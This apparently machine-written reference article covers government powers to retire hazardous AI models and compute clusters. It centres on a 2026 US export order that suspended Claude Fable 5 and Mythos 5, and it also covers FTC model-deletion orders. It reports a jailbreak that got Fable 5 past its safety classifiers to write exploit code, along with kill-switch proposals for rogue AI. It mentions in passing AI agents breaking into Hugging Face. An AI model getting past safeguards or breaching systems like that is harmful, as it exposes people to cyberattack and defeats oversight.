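# Government-directed retirement of AI compute and model versions judged hazardous

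## What a state can retire, and how

Government-directed retirement of AI is the use of state power to withdraw an AI model, or shut down the computing facilities behind it, because officials judge them hazardous. Governments have long retired other assets, including power stations, steelworks and chemical weapons plants. The most prominent AI case so far was in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

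A retirement order is a binding government instruction to suspend, withdraw, delete, close or scrap an AI model or a computing cluster. Most of the practical difficulty comes from the differences between the two, since a model is a file and a cluster is a building full of machines.

### Model weights and chips as targets

A model version is one trained release of an AI model. Training gives the developer a very long list of numbers, the model weights. To run the model, chips combine these numbers with the user's input. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. A new set of weights makes a new version, even if the brand name stays the same.

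These files are smaller than an outsider might expect. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists the sizes of several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, has 27 billion weights and takes up 51.8 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). Eight days after releasing it, Alibaba published a version with the weights rounded to eight bits each, which takes up 28.8 GiB. The two files contain different numbers, but the model is recognisably the same. An order against "the weights" therefore has to say whether it covers rounded copies, and also copies that a customer has trained further.

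Much larger models fit on a portable drive too. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes software that runs a model of about 750 billion weights on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. The whole model takes up 337.6 GiB on disk, or under four bits per weight. Most of the weights are in blocks called "experts", and the model uses only a few of these at each step, so the rest can stay on the disk. This setup is slow and serves one user, so a company with millions of customers still needs a data centre.

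Copying a model's weights takes almost no effort and leaves the original intact. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) groups trained models with data and algorithms for this reason, and cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The number of copies depends on how the developer distributes the model. If customers only send questions to the developer's servers, the weights stay on those servers, and an order to one company can reach every copy. If the developer licenses the model to other firms, which run it on rented machines, the order may have to cover those firms as well. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody knows who has them.

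A compute cluster is many AI chips linked together to train or run large models. It is a physical thing in a known place, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists four properties that make it easier to govern than a file: outsiders can detect it, its holder can exclude other people from using it, an inspector can count the chips, and only a handful of companies can make them. In 2024 the paper's example of a big cluster had 20,000 chips and drew a little over 25 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images and permits to follow the construction of large sites in *AI data centers*. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at the biggest site, which Anthropic and Amazon run at New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with an average of about 800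 for the city of San Diego.

An owner who loses a computing cluster cannot restore it from a backup and would have to pay for a replacement. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion and a 200-megawatt campus about $8.2 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that goes on computing equipment, and the rest on land, buildings and power supply.

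A satellite image of a data centre does not show which models run inside, or whether the machines are doing AI work at all. To find out, an inspector needs records from the operator, which raises privacy questions. An operator could also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, that serving a model to users takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than the site that trained it. Closing a large cluster is therefore a good way to prevent the next model from being trained, but it does little to remove one that already exists. The laptop experiment is an extreme case, but *Computing Power and the Governance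 of Artificial Intelligence* had already estimated in 2024 that running a single copy of a large model took perhaps a few dozen chips.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the readiness of the tools a government would need. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned that AI could cause human extinction. They rated tracking chip shipments and periodically inspecting data centres as high, meaning that no technical hurdle stood in the way. They rated securing weights against theft as medium. Models that run only on designated hardware, which would make a stolen file useless, were rated low because no working prototype existed. These were preliminary judgements from mid-2025 by people who favour building such tools, but the ordering is still plausible because buildings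 are easier to monitor than files that can be copied.

### The ladder of measures

Between leaving a model alone and destroying the machines that run it, a state has a series of steps available.

| Measure | What happens | Can the state reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Some people or some uses lose access | Yes, at once |
| Suspend | Access or operation stops; the owner keeps the weights or machines | Yes |
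| Withdraw or recall | Withdrawal ends supply; recall also takes back what customers already have | Yes, if the developer keeps the weights |
| Delete | The owner erases the weights and their copies | No, unless a copy survives or the developer trains the model again |
| Close a site | The data centre stops work; chips and building remain | Yes, until the owner sells or moves the chips |
| Scrap hardware | The owner or an inspector destroys the chips or makes them permanently unusable | No; only new chips restore the capacity |

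Companies that host models routinely take the milder steps. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends that platforms have written procedures for slowing a customer's access after signs of misuse, suspending the customer, retiring a model version on a set timetable, and closing the platform in a catastrophe. An official who orders one of the first three is asking a company to use controls it probably already has.

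A limited order can lead to a full suspension. The June 2026 order restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Recall and deletion are hard to enforce because models can be copied. If customers reach a model only through the developer's servers, withdrawing it is enough, since they have no copies to return. A recall of an open-weight model is little more than a request. A developer that deletes every copy of a model must train it again to get it back, but one that secretly keeps a copy loses nothing. Because the severity of deletion depends on the developer's good faith, verification (checking by inspection, records or measurement that a retirement has happened and lasts) matters more for deletion than for suspension.

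The measures in the table run from light to heavy, but their target also changes partway down. Deleting a model leaves the cluster free to train a successor, and scrapping the cluster leaves weights stored elsewhere intact. A government that wants to eliminate both a model and the capacity to remake it therefore has to give two orders, quite possibly to different companies. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) stress in *AI Kill Switches* that the party with technical control over a given switch may be a cloud provider, a network operator or the building's owner rather than the developer.

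"Kill switch", the phrase most politicians use, usually means stopping a system quickly while it is doing harm, which is narrower than retirement. DW, the German broadcaster, described the version before the US Congress as companies disabling or throttling a number of technical processes. Colgan and colleagues propose a sequence of steps for such emergencies, from monitoring by the developer to shutting down the model, then the facility, and finally having the utility cut the power. They doubt that the last step would work quickly. Neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power at speed, they conclude, and on-site backup supplies kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. If the firms involved refuse to act, the realistic route is through a court, which takes time. A retirement order can usually allow for that delay, because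 the state is trying to remove the system permanently rather than stop an attack in progress.

### State orders and company decisions

Companies also retire models on their own initiative, mostly because a newer one is cheaper or better. Some promise to do so for safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' published safety policies, quotes one that would consider full removal from the market, or deletion, as a last resort. It criticises the policy for not specifying what would trigger that step. OpenAI began building "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A company can also hold a model back before the public gets it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided on its own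 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release and give it only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software, as Forrest recounts in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (2026).

Voluntary and compulsory retirements can look identical to users, who lose the model either way. But a company that stops voluntarily can restart whenever it chooses, need not prove that it has stopped, and has no claim to compensation. A company ordered to stop cannot restart until the state lifts the order or a court strikes it down.

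In November 2026, Californian officials proposed a plan that would make the developer first responsible for containing a dangerous system. The state would issue a binding shutdown order only if the danger was grave and the company could not or would not act. The order would stay in force while the company appealed, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*). The officials conceded that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

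### Why some want these powers and others fear them

Supporters of shutdown powers mostly start from companies' incentives. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It's web companion to a book about AI and extinction, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off their own revenue and have explained away earlier warning signs. An article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office argues similarly that firms are racing to build technology they cannot control. Lieu, a California Democrat, co-wrote a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems slowed or stopped. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in committee. The public is receptive. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten US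 adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.

Critics raise several objections, which do not all apply to the same models. Forrest warns that action after release will not always succeed, especially where the weights are public. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that critical services may depend on the model that officials turn off. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), argues that a kill switch would itself cause catastrophe.

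Another risk is that governments will use these powers arbitrarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, but also asked for protection against political favouritism. Days later his company received the Commerce Department's letter, which Rozenshtein calls "standardless". Barnett and colleagues want governments to be able to halt AI and accept that this would greatly expand governmental authority, but they argue that governments which wait will need far more intrusive measures later, and that even those may not work.

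The futility objection is strongest for open-weight models and weak for models that stay on one company's servers. The objection about arbitrary power is strongest for hosted models and weak for open-weight ones. A company can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours of receiving a government letter, so a bad or vindictive order does the most harm there before anyone can contest it.

### Paying the owner

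The state also has to decide whether to compel retirement and whether to pay the owner. It can order retirement without compensation, on the ground that nobody has a right to keep a dangerous asset running. It can also order retirement and compensate the owner, or offer a voluntary buyout. Some buyouts use a reverse auction, in which owners bid the payment they would accept to retire their assets and the lowest bids win. In the United States, the Constitution limits this choice because it requires just compensation when government action counts as a taking of private property.

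Owners who expect no compensation have reason to fight a retirement order in court or hide the asset, while those who expect it may build more risky capacity than they otherwise would, a problem economists call moral hazard. It may also be unclear whom to compensate for a cluster. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how leases, joint ventures and private credit increasingly separate the companies that use computing power from those that own it, so closing one campus could cause losses for an AI developer, a landlord and several lenders.

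### Six questions for every case

Retirements of telephone equipment, coal plants and AI models have little in common on the surface. The same six questions make them comparable.

1. What did the state retire? A model version, a cluster, or the right of certain people to use either.
2. What finding triggered it? The trigger may be a test result, an accident, a breach of some unrelated law, or a political judgement that nobody wrote down.
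3. Under what authority did officials act? A statute written for the purpose gives owners more warning than an old power stretched to fit.
4. Who paid? The owner, the taxpayer, the customers, or nobody openly.
5. How did anyone check? An inspector can watch a machine go into a crusher, but proving that no copy of a file remains is much harder.
6. What came back? The usual danger is relocation, the same activity starting again in another place or under another owner. With chips, someone has to move the machines and find power for them. With weights, one surviving copy and some rented computing time will do.

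## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026)

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. By the night of 12 June it had switched off both models for all customers worldwide, and the public could not use Fable again until 1 July. The US Commerce Department brought about the shutdown using export control law, which covers goods, software and technical know-how that cross borders.

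### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had strict safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic provided it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against attack.

Fable's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" in which the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets slightly past them usually reaches only more harmless material. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government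 directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of hacking help.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a narrower way round. They got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

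At 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, officials contacted Anthropic, cited an unspecified threat to national security, and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models or face licensing restrictions. This account comes from an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, and Demir (2026) relayed it for the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The source referred to Anthropic as "we", so this is the company's side of the story. The source also said that Anthropic had already finished pre-release testing with the government, which had approved Fable's deployment.

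Anthropic did not withdraw the models in time, and at 5:21 pm it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduced this wording from Bloomberg. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Bloomberg also reported that he threatened the company with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

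### Why an order about foreigners switched off everyone

Anthropic chose a general shutdown because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that Lutnick had not ordered one. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company would have had to know each user's citizenship and, for immigrants, their residence status. Business customers made this harder, because a company that builds Fable into its own product may have staff and clients of many nationalities whom Anthropic never deals with.

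Reddie remarks in passing that cutting everyone off may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since a total outage attracts far more attention than a partial one. But the company had a few hours' notice and faced a threat of prosecution, so it had good reason to choose the one response that could not breach the order.

### How export law reached an AI model

The order's legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which civilian goods, software and "technology" could help a foreign adversary, and when an exporter needs a licence. "Technology" here includes information, such as a design or a manufacturing method. BIS usually extends these controls by publishing a rule and inviting comments.

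In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells a single company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

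The deemed-export rule extended the order to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. Rozenshtein pointed out that the rule might bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

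Lawyers disagree about whether a customer who types a question into a model on an American server receives an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control.

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, since they are an item that someone could copy and carry abroad. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect some employees and hardly any customers.
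- **Dangerous outputs.** A reply that helps someone write attack software could count as information necessary for developing a controlled item. That would justify blocking such replies. It would justify blocking the whole service only if Anthropic's filters did not work.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what Anthropic understood the order to cover, and it is the hardest to defend.

BIS had taken a narrower view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacked that power. The bill is suggestive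 but not conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

The argument for the government is that old definitions miss what matters about these systems. Reddie explains that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays where it is. If the capability is the dangerous part, giving a foreign user access to it resembles teaching that person controlled know-how. He does not think existing law clearly supports this reading, and he doubts that rules for controlling things can govern capabilities.

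Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Mayer Brown was more sceptical: it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the military-intelligence ground some factual basis, but found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Canadians, for example, lost access under a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence.

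### Two accounts of the hazard

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's version. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's guardrails, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He presented the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety.

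Anthropic's description of the technology partly supports this version. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep hundreds of millions of users from using those abilities. Anthropic also concedes that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks and that someone will probably find a universal one eventually. An official who had just seen one technique succeed might reasonably worry that a determined attacker would find others.

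Anthropic answered that other models could identify the same flaws this technique had exposed. It had tested several, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7 and some of its own older models. All eight models it named, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of the flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that nobody could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to every developer.

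Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and its account changed slightly. On 12 June it described the disclosed jailbreaks as benign or minor and did not mention exploit code. It first mentioned the code in its 30 June post, where it also reported finding that the other models could write it.

Both sides also cited the same government testers. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done this analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true if the testers rated the safeguards highly and officials still judged the remaining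 risk too great. In that case the dispute was more about how much risk is acceptable in a product for the general public, which no law or regulation had specified, than about what Fable had done for Amazon's researchers.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. The administration says the company failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, while Anthropic's side says the company immediately asked what the threat was. Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report and training a better classifier, so a 90-minute deadline left it no real choice but to withdraw the model, unless officials had raised the problem earlier.

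### Lawyers and legislators on the procedure

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, reproduced in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Among other things, they asked when officials had first raised the concern, whether officials had asked the developer to act voluntarily before issuing the directive, whether openly available models had the same capability, what criteria would end the restriction, and who would decide. One of the four, Ted Lieu, supports such powers and is a co-author of the shutdown bill now before Congress.

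In a partial answer in July, Kessler said BIS had not put the order through an interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. He may be right about the letter, but Lutnick had also relied on the provision for emerging technologies, and the House members had asked whether Lutnick had followed that provision's interagency and public-notice process.

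The criticism came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

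The best defence of the letter is that the department needed to act quickly. If a flaw in a widely used model really did give attackers a weapon, months of public consultation would be absurd and would advertise the weakness. Mayer Brown described the department as using the tools it had against what it saw as a significant threat, and noted that the department could write more precise controls later. The need for speed may excuse a letter without reasons on a Friday evening, but it does not excuse leaving the company to guess for another week or two what would satisfy the government.

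### How the models came back

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress and that safeguards were now good enough for some users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the model, therefore returned first, because it had few users and the government had approved each of them.

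Commerce lifted the remaining controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter. Access resumed the next day on Anthropic's own services, and the company promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That is a looser test than those in the two provisions he had relied on.

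Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

The company also made four commitments to the government:

1. Officials will get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
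2. Anthropic will report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and will share its threat intelligence reports before it publishes them.
3. It will create dedicated teams for joint research and set aside computing power for government testing.
4. It will work with officials and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much it conceded under pressure. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked in July how officials could make the next company come forward, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not. The Anthropic order gave developers good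 reason to treat the scheme as mandatory.

Before the order, there was no agreed way to decide when a jailbreak is serious, and Anthropic also proposed one. Its draft, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique are right, that technique would score near zero on the first measure. A regulator could adopt such a scale as a trigger, though it would be relying on a scale designed by the companies it regulates.

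### What the order left alone

Anthropic kept the weights, so it could work on new safeguards during the ban and restore service within a day of the ban being lifted. Nobody closed a data centre or removed a chip, and Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout. The improvements Anthropic described were to the classifiers around the model, so users apparently got back the same model with a stricter filter.

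Any customer could easily confirm that the models had stopped answering on the public service, but outsiders could not check whether foreign employees had stopped using them internally. Commerce had little besides the threat of prosecution to enforce that part of the order.

### What customers lost, and who paid

Customers had used Fable 5 for three days when it became unavailable. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, called the loss a daily threat to its survival. The company had built its platform around the model and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order and stop its enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes its claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Commerce lifted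 the controls a week later, so the court had little left to strike down.

The order also affected organisations that defend networks. They had been using the model to find flaws before attackers did, and they lost access for two weeks because the order was meant to keep it from attackers. Axios reported that the loss of the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

Neither Anthropic nor its customers appear to have received compensation. Anthropic apologised to users, and when Fable returned, subscribers on several plans could use it within their normal allowance for a week before they had to pay extra. The company bore the lost revenue and the cost of the new safeguards. Whether an owner in that position could claim payment for a taking is a separate question of US constitutional law.

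The order left Anthropic with a lasting commercial risk. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes towards it could reduce revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company has raised in a flotation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

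### The supply-chain dispute and the charge of retaliation

Some observers suspected that the June order was a punishment, because the administration had already tried to exclude Anthropic from government work. The Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the company in July 2025, then insisted on being allowed to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

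On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to give way. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence contracts, or use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

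Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she noted that the government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By the time she ruled, the government's lawyers had dropped their claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after the Pentagon installed it. That left only the argument that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a hearing, and that Hegseth had broken the procurement law he relied on. She also noted that he had threatened to call the company essential to national security days before he called it a danger. She permanently barred the government from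 enforcing that designation.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported. This case depended on a 2018 procurement law that defines risk more broadly than the law Lin considered, covering tampering by "any person" rather than sabotage by an "adversary". The majority decided that the government need not prove hostile intent.

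The majority also found that Hegseth had skipped procedures the law requires before a company loses its eligibility, but treated the omission as a harmless error. It concluded that he had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Part of its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had considered what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and dismissed it because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had quickly dealt with the problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

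Neither ruling is final. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant the request, because it had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

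These cases concern the Pentagon's decisions in February and March, not Lutnick's letter, so they do not prove that the letter was retaliation. Some evidence does suggest retaliation. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to expel the company, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. But Amazon, which raised the alarm, was an investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from harming it, and Commerce lifted the order within three weeks, once Anthropic had improved the safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The order is therefore unlikely to have been purely a pretext, though hostility may still explain why Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, got a 90-minute deadline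 and a threat of prosecution.

Because Lutnick gave no reasons, nobody outside the administration can settle the point. A published test would let a court compare Fable 5 with its rivals and ask why only one company received an order. Without one, a judge can only infer motives from tweets and timing.

The same discretion could favour or harm customers as well as developers. In the last days of June, a company could use the world's most capable hacking model only if it was on Lutnick's list. Banks and security firms on the list had an advantage over unlisted competitors, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

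## Consumer-protection orders to delete or halt AI models

The order against Fable 5 let Anthropic keep the weights. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has gone further with smaller systems. Between 2019 and 2023 it ordered several businesses, including Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, WW International and Rite Aid, to destroy algorithms or models they had built or used unlawfully. It relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency did not claim in any of those four cases that a model could do something too dangerous to allow. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general invoked his state's consumer-protection law to try to stop OpenAI from developing new models.

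### Four FTC orders

The first order concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that the FTC found had deceptively harvested Facebook data through an app called GSRApp. The company obtained information about the app's roughly 250,000 to 270,000 users and another 50 to 65 million people, according to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019). Cambridge Analytica had collapsed in 2018 and never answered the complaint, so the commissioners could treat the allegations as facts, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material*.

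The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave Cambridge Analytica ten days from the order's effective date to delete the Facebook data and any work product derived even partly from it, including "any algorithms or equations". Within 30 days, the company had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone it had shared the data with. If an agency such as the UK's data-protection regulator was holding the material, the ten days began when the agency returned it. Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app that collected the data, and Alexander Nix, the company's former chief executive, had accepted similar deletion terms in FTC settlements that July.

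Everalbum, which made a photo app called Ever and also traded as Paravision, was still in business when it settled with the FTC in 2021. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition automatically for all mobile users outside three US states and the European Union, with no way to turn it off. It also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

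Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of departed users. It had 90 days to delete any model or algorithm developed even partly with users' biometric data, which included images of their faces. It also had 90 days to delete face embeddings, the numbers that software uses to represent a face, unless the user had expressly agreed to them. A user's late consent could therefore exempt the embeddings from deletion, but not the models. The company had to swear to each deletion separately and submit a sworn compliance report after a year. The FTC said it would publish that report, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

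In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled claims that Kurbo's weight-management app had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. They paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to destroy the data along with any algorithms derived from it.

The FTC's 2023 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, was more about how the company had used face recognition than about where the data came from. Its stores had used the technology to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that false matches led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers. The order required Rite Aid to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, tell third parties to do the same, and stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

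The FTC relied on Everalbum's sworn statements and on its own power to investigate afterwards. It did not observe the deletion of the models or require an independent audit. For 20 years it could demand records on ten days' notice, interview staff who agreed to talk, and send investigators posing as customers. That may be enough for a small company whose model exists in a few places, since an executive who lies risks prosecution. But an honest executive can swear only to the copies he knows about. Cambridge Analytica had to list the recipients of its data, but Everalbum did not have to list the recipients of its models, so a copy held by a business customer could easily have escaped notice.

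Under the settlement, Everalbum could still train a replacement face recognition model once it had told users what it would do with their photos and they had agreed.

### Could the same reasoning reach a dangerous model?

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, gave the clearest justification for these orders. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes his statement that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, he contrasted the case with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but neither had to give up its algorithms. A company that pays a fine and keeps the model can treat the fine as the price of the data. Deleting only the photos would not help much either, because training spreads each photo's influence across the model's weights, and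 engineers cannot simply remove it.

This reasoning depends on how the developer obtained the training data. A harmless photo sorter trained on improperly obtained pictures must be deleted, while a model that writes attack software can be kept if its data was obtained lawfully. To act against a dangerous capability, the FTC would have to rely on one of the two other grounds in its statute.

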